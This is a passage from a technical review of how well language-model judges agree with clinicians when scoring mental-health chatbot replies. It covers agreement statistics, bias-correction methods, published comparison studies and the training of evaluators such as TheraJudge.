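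A refinement loop revises individual responses, so a system-level figure is little help in predicting whether the loop will revise the right drafts. Badawi and colleagues, the source of the nine-chatbot design, report a consistency ICC of 0.948 for the model o4-mini on guidance. Its mean squared error on the same criterion is 1.114, an RMSE of more than a point. These figures can both be correct only if the ICC was calculated from chatbot averages and the error from single responses.

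Averaging shrinks only errors that are independent from one response to the next. If a judge overrates one chatbot by 0.3 points because it scores that chatbot's warm phrasing too highly, that error remains however many conversations are averaged. System-level scores can therefore be precise and still put chatbots in the wrong order.

### Standing in for a human rater

None of these statistics has a passing score that suits every task, because expert disagreement limits how much agreement a judge can reach, and that limit varies by task. Calderon and colleagues' alternative annotator test avoids a fixed threshold by comparing the judge with each human rater in turn. It requires at least three people to rate the same sample, usually 50 to 100 items.

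The procedure excludes one rater, then compares the judge's score and the excluded rater's score on each item with the remaining raters' scores. Whichever is closer wins the item, and a tie counts as a win for both. Suppose three clinicians score a reply 2, 3 and 4, and the judge scores it 3. If the first clinician is excluded, the remaining scores are 3 and 4. The judge's root mean squared error (RMSE) against them is 0.71 and the excluded clinician's is 1.58, so the judge wins that item.

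Let ρ_judge be the share of items on which the judge does at least as well as the excluded person, and ρ_human the share on which the person does at least as well as the judge. A paired t-test then checks whether

ρ_judge > ρ_human − ε

The allowance ε reflects how much cheaper the judge is than human raters. Calderon and colleagues set it at 0.1 for crowd workers, 0.15 for skilled raters and 0.2 for experts. They repeat the comparison for each rater, correct for the number of tests, and let the judge replace human raters if it beats at least half of them.

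An allowance of 0.2 is generous. Given enough items, a judge could pass if it did at least as well as a clinician on 60% of them while the clinician did at least as well as the judge on 75%. That may be sensible for labelling a research dataset, but a developer doesn't have to use the same allowance when the judge decides which replies reach a distressed person.

The results also varied within a single task. One of the ten datasets contained four experts' ratings of language models' emotional support for queer young people. GPT-4o passed overall, beating three of the four experts. When Calderon and colleagues split the ratings into ten aspects, every model passed on sensitivity, only one or two passed on each of five other aspects, and none passed on the remaining four. The models date from 2024, so the variation between aspects is more informative than the scores themselves.

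The original test requires the same people to rate all the items, which busy clinicians often cannot do. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) removes that requirement. It repeatedly draws a random sample of items with at least three human ratings each, replaces one rating per item with the judge's, and compares Krippendorff's alpha before and after. With the default settings, the judge passes if the replacement increases disagreement (1 − α) by no more than 10% in at least 95% of the samples. For example, an alpha of 0.50 may fall to no lower than 0.45.

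Across 20 datasets and 18 models, judges passed the test in 71 of 201 combinations with a standard prompt that asked for step-by-step reasoning, and in 95 when each used its best prompt. About 100 items were often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against running the test when agreement among the human raters is below 0.2, because the raters then share too little judgement for the model to preserve. In Jafari and colleagues' study, the psychiatrists' ICCs for boundaries and the two harm factors were all below that level. ICC and alpha differ, but they are similar enough to suggest that the test would mean little on these criteria, where a replacement for scarce experts would need the most scrutiny.

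A judge can also pass the test while overlooking minority opinions or rare failures. Calderon and colleagues prove that the ideal judge under their test returns the average of the human scores, or the majority vote for categories. A judge would therefore get the best possible score by giving a 3 whenever psychiatrists with opposing outlooks gave 2 and 4. They offer a variant that protects minority opinions, and Omar and colleagues suggest testing each group of raters separately. Rare failures are easy to miss when the sample is small. If 2% of replies are unsafe, a random sample of 100 contains about two of them, so a judge can miss both and still pass easily.

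### More than one defensible rating

The measures so far use only the one score each rater gave, even if the rater would have accepted others. If clinicians and a judge would all accept either 3 or 4, but the clinicians habitually choose 3 and the judge 4, exact agreement is 0% even though nobody disagrees about the reply. The reverse also happens when raters give the same score but differ on which other scores they would accept.

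Guerdan and colleagues prove that when raters choose a single score, their ratings cannot show which other scores they would have accepted, unless the instructions specify how to choose among acceptable scores. Collecting more ratings of the same kind does not help. In their alternative, raters mark every score they consider reasonable. A developer then calculates how often humans and the judge mark each score for each item, and compares the two sets of frequencies by mean squared error.

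The change can reorder the judges. On toxic comments, Mistral Small was the best of eight models by this method and second worst by the usual one. The final version of the paper, *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, covers 11 rating tasks and reports a loss of up to 31% from choosing a judge the usual way. These figures depend on simulations of which other options people would have accepted, run under a range of conditions, because the existing datasets held only single-choice human ratings. When people rarely saw a second option as reasonable, the best conventional measure, which compares whole distributions of ratings, did nearly as well.

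A rubric can easily include an "unclear" option or state which score to give in a borderline case. For teams that have already collected single-choice ratings, Guerdan and colleagues found that rating about 100 items both ways recovered most of the benefit. In a refinement loop, the borderline rule is effectively a safety policy, because someone has to decide in advance whether to send back a reply that is unsafe on one reasonable reading and acceptable on another.

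### Correcting a judge's average

If a judge's errors are stable, a small sample of expert ratings can remove them from an average. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) divides the methods for doing this into those that model the judge's error rates and those that do not.

The first kind suits yes-or-no verdicts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, use a formula from disease screening. Let θ be the true share of acceptable responses and p the share that the judge accepts. Let q₁ be the chance that the judge accepts an acceptable response and q₀ the chance that it rejects an unacceptable one. The judge's acceptances are a mixture of correct ones and mistakes:

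p = q₁θ + (1 − q₀)(1 − θ)

Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

Suppose a judge accepts 90% of good responses (q₁ = 0.9) and rejects 70% of bad ones (q₀ = 0.7). If it accepts 60% of all responses, the estimated share of good responses is (0.6 + 0.7 − 1) / (0.9 + 0.7 − 1), or 50%. The denominator, known as Youden's J, approaches zero when the judge is near chance, so small errors in the estimates of q₁ and q₀ then cause large errors in the result.

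Prediction-powered inference needs no model of the errors and also works for ratings from 1 to 5. The judge scores a large set of responses, experts score a small random sample, and the developer subtracts the judge's average error on that sample:

corrected average = judge's average on the large set − average of (judge − expert) on the sample

If the judge averages 4.3 on 10,000 replies, and on 200 expert-rated replies it scores 0.5 points higher than the experts on average, the corrected average is 3.8. The gain in precision over using the expert ratings alone depends on how much the judge's errors vary compared with the expert scores. If the standard deviation is 0.8 for the errors and 1.0 for the expert scores, the corrected average is about as precise as one from 310 expert ratings without the judge. If the errors varied more than the expert scores, the developer would get a more precise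 average by ignoring the judge. A refinement called PPI++ weights the judge's scores according to how useful they are.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that prediction-powered inference has less random error than the error-rate formula in large samples of yes-or-no verdicts. Lee and colleagues show that prediction-powered inference can become biased when the expert-rated sample has a different mix of good and bad responses from the large set, whereas the error-rate formula remains valid as long as q₀ and q₁ stay the same.

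That condition often fails when the responses come from different models. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had Mistral Large grade answers to biology exam questions. Its J was 0.38 on answers from one model and 0.09 on answers from another. Correcting both models' scores with the judge's error rates on one model's answers can reverse a comparison, and in the biology case it led to the confident conclusion that the better model was worse. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. Lee and colleagues also recommend intervals that include the uncertainty from the expert sample, which raw judge averages omit.

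A judge's error can also differ between first and final drafts. Suppose it overrates first drafts by 0.3 points and final drafts by 0.7. A loop that improved nothing would appear to gain 0.4 points. A correction based only on first drafts would not remove this false gain, so experts need to rate samples of both. Lee and colleagues also assume that human raters agree or have already resolved their disagreements. If psychiatrist C supplied the ratings for boundaries, the corrected average would reflect C's standard.

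Even a perfect correction doesn't make the feedback on a single draft more reliable. Subtracting 0.5 from every score removes general leniency, but a developer could do the same by raising the pass mark. The subtraction doesn't change the order of two drafts, reduce the random error in either score, or fix a mistaken critique. In the rare-failures example, the judge flagged 2% of responses and 2% really were unsafe, so its average needed no correction. Ten unsafe responses still passed, and from the error rates a developer can learn only that about 1 in 98 of the passed responses is unsafe, not which ones.

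## How well prompted judges match clinicians

A prompted judge needs only a rubric and an instruction, so it is the easiest way to add scores to a refinement loop. For that use, its scores must match experts' ratings of single responses (premise 2). Several teams have compared prompted judges with clinicians in mental health and general medicine, and found agreement ranging from excellent to no better than chance.

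### Ranking chatbots and scoring replies

The largest comparison comes from MentalAlign-70k, the collection of ratings behind the worked case. Badawi and colleagues had four prompted judges (GPT-4o, o4-mini, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) score the same replies as the experts. They excluded each judge's scores for replies from its own model.

The table gives the range across the four judges. The consistency ICCs compare chatbots' average scores, not single replies. The last column is the typical error left on a single reply after subtracting the judge's average bias, calculated from the biases and mean squared errors that the team published.

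| Criterion | Experts' averages, lowest to highest chatbot | Consistency ICC | Judges' bias | Remaining error on one reply |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 3.07–4.51 | 0.85–0.95 | +0.25 to +0.77 | 0.93–1.06 |
| Informativeness | 3.32–4.76 | 0.86–0.92 | −0.14 to +0.46 | 0.86–1.01 |
| Relevance | 4.08–4.89 | 0.31–0.73 | +0.05 to +0.43 | 0.79–1.00 |
| Safety | 4.46–4.96 | 0.26–0.69 | +0.12 to +0.25 | 0.64–0.71 |
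| Empathy | 3.62–4.60 | 0.84–0.91 | +0.58 to +0.82 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Helpfulness | 3.20–4.72 | 0.73–0.90 | +0.43 to +0.75 | 0.83–0.89 |
| Understanding | 4.07–4.89 | 0.36–0.87 | +0.03 to +0.40 | 0.80–1.04 |

The judges' rankings of the chatbots closely matched the experts' on guidance and informativeness. A developer could use any of the four judges to find out which chatbot tends to give the most concrete advice. But their guidance scores for single replies were off by about a full point, a larger error than for most other criteria. In a feedback loop with a pass mark of 3, a reply that the experts would give a 2 would often pass.

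Safety has the lowest ICCs, and Badawi and colleagues conclude that judges cannot yet assess it reliably. The ICCs are weak evidence for this because the experts' average safety scores were bunched near the top of the scale. The same was true of relevance and understanding, the other two criteria with ICCs below 0.5. Each ICC is also calculated from only nine averages. GPT-4o's ICC for safety was 0.48, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.12 to 0.86, which ranges from nearly useless to good.

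Better evidence is how rarely the judges marked a reply down. o4-mini's safety scores averaged 4.97, so it gave at least 96% of replies a 5. The experts averaged 4.72 on the same replies. The scale stops at 5, so o4-mini's average could exceed theirs by at most 0.28, and its bias of 0.25 looks small only because of that limit.

All four judges also overrated empathy, GPT-4o by 0.82 points. Raising the pass mark would not correct this, because GPT-4o's empathy scores averaged 4.78, near the top of the scale.

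Some of the mismatch probably comes from errors by the experts, who spent roughly 80 to 170 hours on 70,000 ratings, or 4 to 9 seconds on each.

### Faults that judges miss

Average scores can't show whether a judge notices the specific faults that clinicians object to. *CounselBench* (Li, Yao and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 questions from the public counselling forum CounselChat. For each question, five mental health professionals rated answers from GPT-4, Llama 3.3, Gemini 1.5 Pro and a human therapist, without knowing the source of each answer. The 100 professionals who took part agreed well with one another (Krippendorff's alpha of 0.72 to 0.83, depending on the criterion). Nine language models then rated the same answers on the same criteria.

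Most judges gave higher scores than the professionals did. All nine gave the answers the lowest toxicity scores, even where professionals had flagged something harmful or inappropriate. Li and colleagues also had the judges pick out sentences that contained medical advice, factual errors or toxic language. Most judges found none of the incorrect or toxic sentences that at least two professionals had flagged. The professionals rated Llama 3.3 highest overall, at 4.29 out of 5, but they also flagged 14% of its answers for medical advice that only a licensed professional should give.

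Li and colleagues add that the judges, apart from GPT-5, ranked the chatbots differently from the professionals. Their main example is that every judge put Gemini above GPT-4 for overall quality, but this is weak evidence because the professionals' averages for the two were nearly tied, at 3.26 and 3.28.

The team's second experiment is more convincing. Ten of the professionals wrote 120 questions designed to provoke six faults, such as recommending a medication or making unsupported assumptions about the user. Nine models answered the questions, and five other practitioners marked whether each answer contained the fault its question was meant to provoke. Eight prompted judges did the same task, given a definition and an example of each fault. The best of them, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, reached an F1 score of 0.50. F1 combines the share of real faults a judge catches with the share of its flags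 that are correct, and a perfect score is 1.

The practitioners found the intended fault in about 26% of answers, averaged over the models and faults. A judge that flagged every answer would therefore have scored about 0.42, higher than GPT-4's 0.35. A judge that never flagged anything would have been right about 74% of the time, which equals the highest accuracy any of the eight reached.

Omissions may be even harder to detect, because nothing in the text is wrong. In *Same Verdict, Different Reasons*, DeLucia, Huang and colleagues (2026) had judges look for incomplete answers to patients' medical questions. One of their datasets contains 540 answers to questions about young adults' mental health and prenatal care. Clinicians had listed each answer's omissions and how much harm each could do. An answer counted as incomplete if the potential harm from any omission was worse than mild.

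DeLucia and colleagues measured performance by AUC, the chance that a judge scores a randomly chosen incomplete answer below a randomly chosen complete one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Across three judge models and several rubrics, the AUC on these answers ranged from 0.49 to 0.56. To catch 90% of the incomplete answers, clinicians would still have had to read at least 90% of the answers, so the judges would have saved them almost no work. The best AUC on a second dataset was 0.66, but that dataset's labels are less reliable because GPT-4.1 decided which answers were complete by applying physicians' criteria.

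Even when the judge's verdict was right, its reason was often different. Among answers that were incomplete according to both the judge and the reference, the omissions cited were the same in 24.6% of cases, partly overlapped in 45.2% and were entirely different in 30.2%. These figures are approximate because GPT-5 Mini, also one of the judges, sorted the cases. In one example about lifting weights during pregnancy, the clinician wanted a warning about weights that could drop on the abdomen. The judge instead listed signs that the person should stop exercising and conditions such as pre-eclampsia.

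A generator that followed this critique would write a longer answer and still leave out the clinician's warning. DeLucia and colleagues make the same point about automatic rewriting in general. But neither list of omissions is obviously wrong, and a second clinician might have named yet another omission.

When a judge passed an answer that clinicians considered incomplete, its explanation did not mention the missing content in 49–77% of cases, depending on the rubric. When a judge flagged an answer that clinicians accepted, the reason was usually that the answer lacked extra information they considered optional. Such feedback would tend to make replies longer without making them safer.

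### Questions about specific acts

Judges have done much better with rubrics that break safety into specific acts. Bentley and colleagues gave four judges the same 30-item form that their clinicians used to rate how chatbots handle suicide risk. They used 90 simulated conversations, in which one language model played a user and GPT-4o, GPT-5 or Gemini 3 Pro replied. Three of the six clinicians rated each conversation on five dimensions, such as whether the chatbot asked directly about suicidal thoughts and whether it guided the user to human help.

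Krippendorff's alpha between each judge and the clinicians' majority rating was 0.77 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 0.78 for GPT-5.2, 0.81 for GPT-4o and 0.82 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The clinicians' alpha with one another was 0.77, but that figure compares individual ratings, not a majority. Adding a judge to the panel as an extra rater is a fairer test, and adding GPT-4o barely changed the panel's agreement, from 0.77 to 0.76.

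Alpha does not show how many dangerous conversations a judge misses. The four judges missed between 15% and 23% of the cases that clinicians rated as having high potential for harm. GPT-5.2 missed the fewest. Sonnet 4.5 missed the most despite having the highest alpha, so a developer who chose by alpha alone would pick the judge that was worst at catching these cases.

Across all comparisons with individual clinicians, GPT-4o gave slightly fewer high-harm ratings than the clinicians did. It missed 61 of their high-harm ratings and gave 53 where the clinician did not. Its most common disagreement, 20% of the 232, was to find high potential for harm where the clinician saw best practice, which on its own suggests a cautious judge. GPT-4o tended to be stricter than the clinicians about guiding users to human care and more lenient about whether the chatbot had checked for risk.

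Agreement was also higher when the simulated user was in imminent danger or spoke openly about it. Subtle cases may be underrepresented, because clinicians' ratings of how openly the simulated users disclosed their thoughts matched the intended level only 36.5% of the time. All the authors and raters worked for Spring Health, the mental health provider that developed the rubric, so the results need independent testing.

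In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations*, Reese, Haimes and colleagues (2026) also used specific questions, about replies to people with psychosis. They turned 16 clinical case descriptions into first-person messages, collected replies from four chatbots and wrote seven yes-or-no questions about each reply. Five clinicians advised on the questions, but the two people who supplied the reference answers had no clinical training, so the study does not directly measure agreement with clinicians.

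Gemini 2.5 Pro reached a kappa of 0.75 with the reference answers, Qwen 0.68 and Kimi 0.56. Agreement depended heavily on the question. Gemini matched the reference perfectly on whether a reply failed to suggest professional help, but a majority vote of the three judges reached a kappa of only 0.34 on whether a reply embellished the user's delusion.

The embellishment question can matter a great deal. One message described forces trying to kill the writer and take away their power to grant wishes. Llama replied that the writer's powers were a gift and suggested a protective barrier, "physical or metaphysical". A loop built on these judges would probably detect if a reply like this lacked a referral, but it might leave the rest of the advice unchanged.

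### Strict judges

Judges can also be harsher than clinicians. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants that talk to simulated primary care patients and can book appointments or request prescriptions. Eight clinicians and a panel of two recent models, Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, scored the same sample of 75 conversations. On a five-point scale, the panel's scores averaged 0.95 points lower than the clinicians' for safety, 0.52 lower for triage, and 0.67 lower for carrying out tasks correctly.

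The rubric may explain part of this. It requires a score of 1 for certain failures, such as giving no crisis resources in a mental health emergency, even if the rest of the conversation is good. A language model may apply such a rule literally where a clinician would make allowances.

Vatanparvar and colleagues consider strictness desirable in healthcare because it makes the panel more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a problem. The average difference can't establish that the panel errs this way, since a judge could score most conversations too low and still miss the dangerous ones. In a refinement loop, a false alarm can also needlessly change the reply the user reads, for example by adding a hotline number and warnings to a reply about exam nerves.

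The team's main measure of agreement, whether scores fall within one point of each other, is also lenient. By that measure, the panel and the clinicians agreed in 79% to 93% of conversations, depending on the criterion. A judge that gave every reply in Badawi and colleagues' study a 5 for safety would have agreed with the experts at least 85% of the time. Vatanparvar and colleagues' test was harder than Badawi and colleagues' because it deliberately included very good and very bad conversations. But they also reviewed the clinicians' disagreements with the panel during practice rounds, which may have drawn the clinicians' scores towards the panel's.

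A judge's strictness can depend more on its setup than on the answers it scores. On DeLucia and colleagues' 540 answers, Llama 3.3 with a three-point scale caught none of the incomplete ones, while GPT-5 Mini with a checklist flagged practically every answer. Both had an AUC of 0.50, which is no better than chance. Adding examples and more detailed instructions to the three-point prompt made GPT-5 Mini stricter but hardly better at telling complete answers from incomplete ones. The share of incomplete answers it caught rose from 52% to 82%, but its AUC only rose from 0.55 to 0.56.

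| Study | Raters | Unit scored | Statistic | Result | Direction of error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Badawi and colleagues | 3 experts with psychiatric training | Chatbot averages | Consistency ICC | 0.26–0.95 | Mostly lenient, especially on empathy |
| Li and colleagues | 5 practitioners, for the provoked faults | Single answers | F1 | 0.35–0.50 | Lenient in the separate rating experiment |
| DeLucia and colleagues | Clinicians, for the 540 answers | Single answers | AUC | 0.49–0.56 | Depends on judge and rubric |
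| Bentley and colleagues | 6 clinicians from one company | Whole conversations | Krippendorff's alpha | 0.77–0.82 | Balanced overall for GPT-4o |
| Reese and colleagues | 2 people without clinical training | Single replies | Cohen's kappa | 0.56–0.75 | – |
| Vatanparvar and colleagues | 8 clinicians | Whole conversations | Agreement within one point | 79–93% | Strict, especially on safety |

### Agreement among judges

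Some teams use several judges, hoping their errors will cancel out. *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), a clinician-reviewed set of mental health conversations, uses judges from more than one vendor. This makes the results less dependent on any one company's model, but it can't reveal a mistake that all the judges share.

Different judges sometimes make the same mistakes. In Li and colleagues' study, nine judges agreed that none of the answers was toxic, and the professionals disagreed with all nine. In Bentley and colleagues' study, GPT-4o and Sonnet 4.5 agreed more closely with each other (0.87) than either did with the clinicians. Running the same judge again is even less informative than adding a second judge, since each judge's five runs agreed at 0.92 or above.

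On DeLucia and colleagues' second dataset, judges that used the physicians' checklists reached AUCs of 0.85 to 0.93, far above every other result. GPT-4.1 had produced the reference labels from the same checklists, so the high figures mostly reflected agreement between models. The team therefore excluded them from its main analysis.

Voting removes errors that judges make independently, but weaker judges can outvote a better one. Reese and colleagues' three-model jury reached a kappa of 0.74, slightly below the 0.75 of its best member. Vatanparvar and colleagues tried larger panels and found that weaker models reduced agreement with clinicians, so they kept only two models.

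### Why the results differ

The studies conflict partly because their judges scored different things. Judges matched clinicians best on chatbot averages or whole conversations. A conversation of up to 20 turns gives a judge a lot of text to work with, and one serious failure anywhere in it can settle the rating. A feedback loop has to judge one reply at a time, and the evidence that judges match clinicians on single replies is much weaker. It consists of errors of 0.6 to 1.1 points in Badawi et al., a best F1 of 0.50 in Li et al. and a best AUC of 0.56 in DeLucia et al.

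Newer judge models don't consistently match clinicians better than older ones. GPT-4o, from 2024, matched clinicians as well as GPT-5.2 did on the suicide-risk form. On the faults that Li and colleagues provoked, GPT-5 and the older GPT-4.1 both scored 0.49. Claude Opus 4.8 was still lenient about overall quality in Kiuchi and colleagues' Japanese counselling study. Newer models do have some advantages, as GPT-5 came closest to the professionals' ranking of chatbots, but developers can't assume that a newer judge will avoid an older one's errors.

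The rubric probably matters more. Judges agreed best with people on fixed questions about things anyone can find in the text, such as whether a reply suggests professional help. But a detailed rubric is not enough by itself. When DeLucia and colleagues had the judges write their own checklist for each question behind the 540 answers, the AUC stayed at 0.50 to 0.51, about chance.

Rubrics also conflict about what makes a good reply. Badawi and colleagues' guidance criterion gives higher scores for concrete next steps. Professionals in Li and colleagues' study flagged suggestions such as mindfulness or cognitive behavioural therapy because they thought a clinician needed to adapt these to the person. Reese and colleagues' questions for psychosis count any practical advice beyond a referral as a fault. The invented revision in the worked case suggests writing down one worry when it comes. This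 would gain marks for guidance but could count as a fault under a rubric like Reese and colleagues'. Developers therefore need to retest a judge that matches clinicians on one rubric before using it with another.

Much of the testing has concentrated on emergencies, which are well suited to questions about specific acts. For example, a prompted judge can check fairly well whether a reply to a suicidal person includes a crisis number. A list of required acts is a poor guide to whether a reply fits the situation of someone who asks how to talk to an estranged sister. OpenAI's *Introducing MentalHealthBench* (2026), which presents a benchmark developed with more than 80 licensed experts, criticises earlier evaluations for focusing on emergencies and for using broad, predefined criteria.

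## Training an evaluator on clinicians' ratings

A prompted judge uses a written rubric that describes good practice. A developer who has collected clinicians' ratings can instead train a model to reproduce them, and the model may learn distinctions missing from the rubric. The common methods are supervised fine-tuning, reward modelling and reinforcement learning.

### From ratings to a trained evaluator

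In supervised fine-tuning, the evaluator reads a message and a reply and writes its scores as text. For each rated reply, training reduces the loss

L = −[log p(y₁) + … + log p(y₇)]

where yₖ is the clinician's score on criterion k and p(yₖ) is the probability that the evaluator gives that score. If the clinician gave a 1 for guidance and the evaluator gives that score a probability of 0.2, guidance adds 1.61 to the loss. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts this to 0.22. The loss ignores how the remaining probability is divided, so an evaluator torn between 1 and 2 does no better than one torn between 1 and 5. When nearly every safety score in the data is a 5, the evaluator can also keep its loss low by almost always answering 5.

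For a reward model, which learns from pairs of replies, the loss is the negative logarithm of the Bradley–Terry probability of the clinician's choice:

L = −log σ(R(c, a) − R(c, b))

In this loss, c is the message, a is the reply the clinician preferred and b is the other reply, while R and σ are again the reward and the logistic function. The loss is 0.69 when the two rewards are equal, 0.13 when the preferred reply's reward is 2 points higher and 2.13 when it is 2 points lower. Developers can build the pairs from ordinary ratings, and ten rated replies to one message give up to 45 pairs. If one clinician rated both replies, that clinician's general strictness cancels out. But a pair scored 5 and 4 counts as much as a pair scored 5 and 1. A refinement loop could use the trained model to choose between drafts, but the developer would need rated examples to set a pass mark.

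Reinforcement learning has the evaluator write complete judgements and rewards the good ones. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), a method developed for mathematical reasoning, does this in four steps:

1. The evaluator judges the same reply several times. The judgements differ because text generation is partly random.
2. A program gives each judgement a reward, for example for being close to the clinician's scores.
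3. The program compares each reward with the rest of the group: advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation.
4. An update to the parameters makes judgements with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. A limit on the size of the update keeps a few lucky samples from changing the model too much.

In the worked case, the experts gave the Qwen-3 reply a 1 for guidance. Suppose an evaluator scores the reply four times, giving 1, 2, 2 and 3, and the reward is minus the distance between its score and the experts' score. The rewards are 0, −1, −1 and −2, so the advantages are +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. The update makes a score of 1 more likely and a score of 3 less likely.

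Unlike the fine-tuning loss, this reward depends on how far the evaluator's score is from the clinician's. It also lets the evaluator write out its reasoning before scoring, without clinicians having to supply example reasoning. Its weakness is that the evaluator learns nothing from a reply if all the judgements in the group earn the same reward, because every advantage is then 0. This is likely to happen often on a criterion where the evaluator nearly always answers 5.

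### TheraJudge

Rahman and colleagues compared fine-tuning and GRPO, starting both from Qwen2.5-7B, a model small enough for a clinic to run on its own hardware. They took 10,000 rated replies from MentalAlign-70k and used 8,000 for training and 2,000 for testing. They put all replies to a message in the same set and tried to keep messages with similar meanings together. Since the original experts rated ten replies to each of 1,000 messages, the training set probably covers about 800 messages and the test set about 200.

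For GRPO, the evaluator wrote 16 judgements at a time, each with seven scores from 1 to 5. One part of the reward penalised badly formatted output, such as a judgement that left out a criterion. Training took about two hours on two high-end graphics processors. The team named the resulting evaluator TheraJudge.

The table shows the consistency ICC with the experts at each stage. For each criterion, the last column gives the best result among the four prompted judges that Badawi and colleagues had tested.

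| Criterion | Untrained | Fine-tuned | TheraJudge (GRPO) | Best prompted judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guidance | 0.650 | 0.929 | 0.989 | 0.948 |
| Informativeness | 0.802 | 0.895 | 0.983 | 0.918 |
| Relevance | 0.519 | 0.760 | 0.960 | 0.730 |
| Safety | 0.145 | 0.605 | 0.879 | 0.685 |
| Empathy | 0.616 | 0.874 | 0.932 | 0.906 |
| Helpfulness | 0.761 | 0.921 | 0.945 | 0.900 |
| Understanding | 0.870 | 0.803 | 0.960 | 0.871 |
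| Average | 0.623 | 0.827 | 0.949 | – |

With fine-tuning alone, the small model matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best prompted judge overall, which averaged 0.830. GRPO then improved the model's performance on every criterion, including understanding, where fine-tuning had made it worse. TheraJudge was also much less lenient than prompted judges. Its absolute-agreement ICC, which falls when a judge consistently scores too high, was 0.919 for empathy, compared with 0.288 for GPT-4o.

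Rahman and colleagues also tried smaller groups. The average ICC was 0.924 with 4 judgements per group, 0.900 with 8 and 0.949 with 16. The average was lowest with groups of 8, and safety was best with groups of 4, although they describe the results as steady improvement with group size. Differences this small could easily come from chance variation between training runs.

### Errors on single replies

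These ICCs compare averages for nine sources of replies, so they can be excellent even when the scores for individual replies are inaccurate. On single replies, TheraJudge's typical error (RMSE) was 0.82 points. The next table compares that error with some alternatives. The last four errors are calculated from the averages, standard deviations and errors in Badawi and colleagues' paper.

| Evaluator | Average consistency ICC | Typical error on one reply |
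|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, untrained | 0.62 | 1.17 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, fine-tuned | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| TheraJudge | 0.95 | 0.82 |
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.74 | 1.00 |
| GPT-4o, minus its average bias on each criterion | 0.74 | 0.82 |
| The criterion's average score for every reply | 0 | 0.95 |
| The source's average score for every reply | close to 1 | 0.78–0.80 |

The first three errors come from the 2,000 test replies and the others from about 9,000 replies, so small differences mean little. Even so, the fine-tuned model was no more accurate on single replies than a rule that gives every reply the same score. TheraJudge did better than that rule, but only as well as GPT-4o does when the average bias in GPT-4o's scores is subtracted. That correction requires a small sample of expert ratings and no training.

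The last row describes an evaluator that identifies the source of a reply, either a particular chatbot or the counselling dataset, and returns that source's usual scores without assessing the reply itself. It would rank the sources almost perfectly and match TheraJudge on single replies, but it would be useless in a refinement loop, where every draft comes from the same generator.

The published results can't show how much of TheraJudge's performance comes from recognising sources in this way. Rahman and colleagues used different messages for training and testing but apparently not different chatbots, so replies from the same chatbots probably appear in both sets. Chatbots have recognisable habits of phrasing and layout that a trained model could pick up. The team could easily check whether TheraJudge's scores follow the experts' scores among replies from a single chatbot. They could also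 train on all the chatbots but one and test on the one left out, which would take only two hours per run.

Some of the 0.82 is also noise in the experts' ratings, which training cannot remove. The published totals work out to one expert score per reply and criterion, so there is no way to estimate how much of the 0.82 is noise.

### The safety result

Safety improved the most, from 0.145 to 0.879, but this figure is the least certain. The printed 95% confidence interval runs from 0.561 to 0.958. The same table gives the interval's width as 0.901, although the two ends are 0.397 apart. If the width is right, the lower end is near 0.06 and the result is compatible with almost no agreement. Rahman and colleagues print similarly mismatched widths for safety with groups of 4 and 8, and they rate the precision of the safety result "Poor".

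An evaluator could get a high safety ICC without being able to recognise danger, because chatbots in this dataset that scored well on one criterion tended to score well on the others. The experts gave GPT-4o the highest average on all seven criteria and Qwen-3 the lowest. An evaluator that ignored safety and used the experts' relevance scores as its safety scores would have a consistency ICC for safety of about 0.90 across the nine chatbots, slightly above TheraJudge's.

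The paper does not report TheraJudge's sensitivity to replies that experts rated 1 or 2 for safety, a figure that would be more useful for a refinement loop. It could be calculated from the existing ratings, although a test set with an average safety score above 4.7 will contain few such replies.

### What GRPO rewarded

Rahman and colleagues define the main part of the reward as

R(c, r) = w₁y₁(c, r) + … + w₇y₇(c, r)

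where yₖ is "the predicted score" for criterion k. The weights add up to 1, with empathy weighted most heavily (0.25), then safety (0.20) and helpfulness (0.15). The formula contains no human rating. Taken literally, it rewards the evaluator for giving high scores.

In the earlier example with judgements of 1, 2, 2 and 3, this reward would reverse the advantages, making the correct score of 1 less likely and the 3 more likely. Training would eventually produce an evaluator that gave every reply a 5 on every criterion.

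The results rule this out. An evaluator that always answered 5 would have an ICC of 0 and a typical error of about 1.27 points, worse than the untrained model. The reward must therefore have used the experts' scores, most likely by measuring how close each judgement came to them. The paper's appendix mentions only "rubric-based reward signals" for comparing the 16 samples, so it does not confirm this.

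The formula would make sense for training a chatbot, with a finished evaluator supplying the scores. *TherapyGym*, by Huang, Chbeir and colleagues, uses GRPO this way to fine-tune a therapy chatbot whose conversations a judge evaluates. Rahman and colleagues may have printed a generator's reward in place of an evaluator's. Either way, another team could not rebuild TheraJudge from the paper alone, because they would need to know whether a two-point error was penalized more than a one-point error, and whether errors on empathy really counted two and a half times as much as errors on guidance.

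### Labels from another model

Expert ratings are expensive, so some developers have a language model label the training data and ask experts to check only a sample. *Preference Learning Unlocks LLMs’ Psycho-Counseling Skills* (2025) describes one such dataset, PsychoCounsel-Preference, which covers 26,483 client statements on 42 topics. Several language models replied to each statement, and GPT-4o assessed the replies against counselling principles, such as whether a reply encourages clients to explore their own thoughts and supports their autonomy. The researchers trained reward models on the resulting pairs of replies with the Bradley–Terry loss. Two therapists checked 200 of the pairs, and the paper reports strong agreement.

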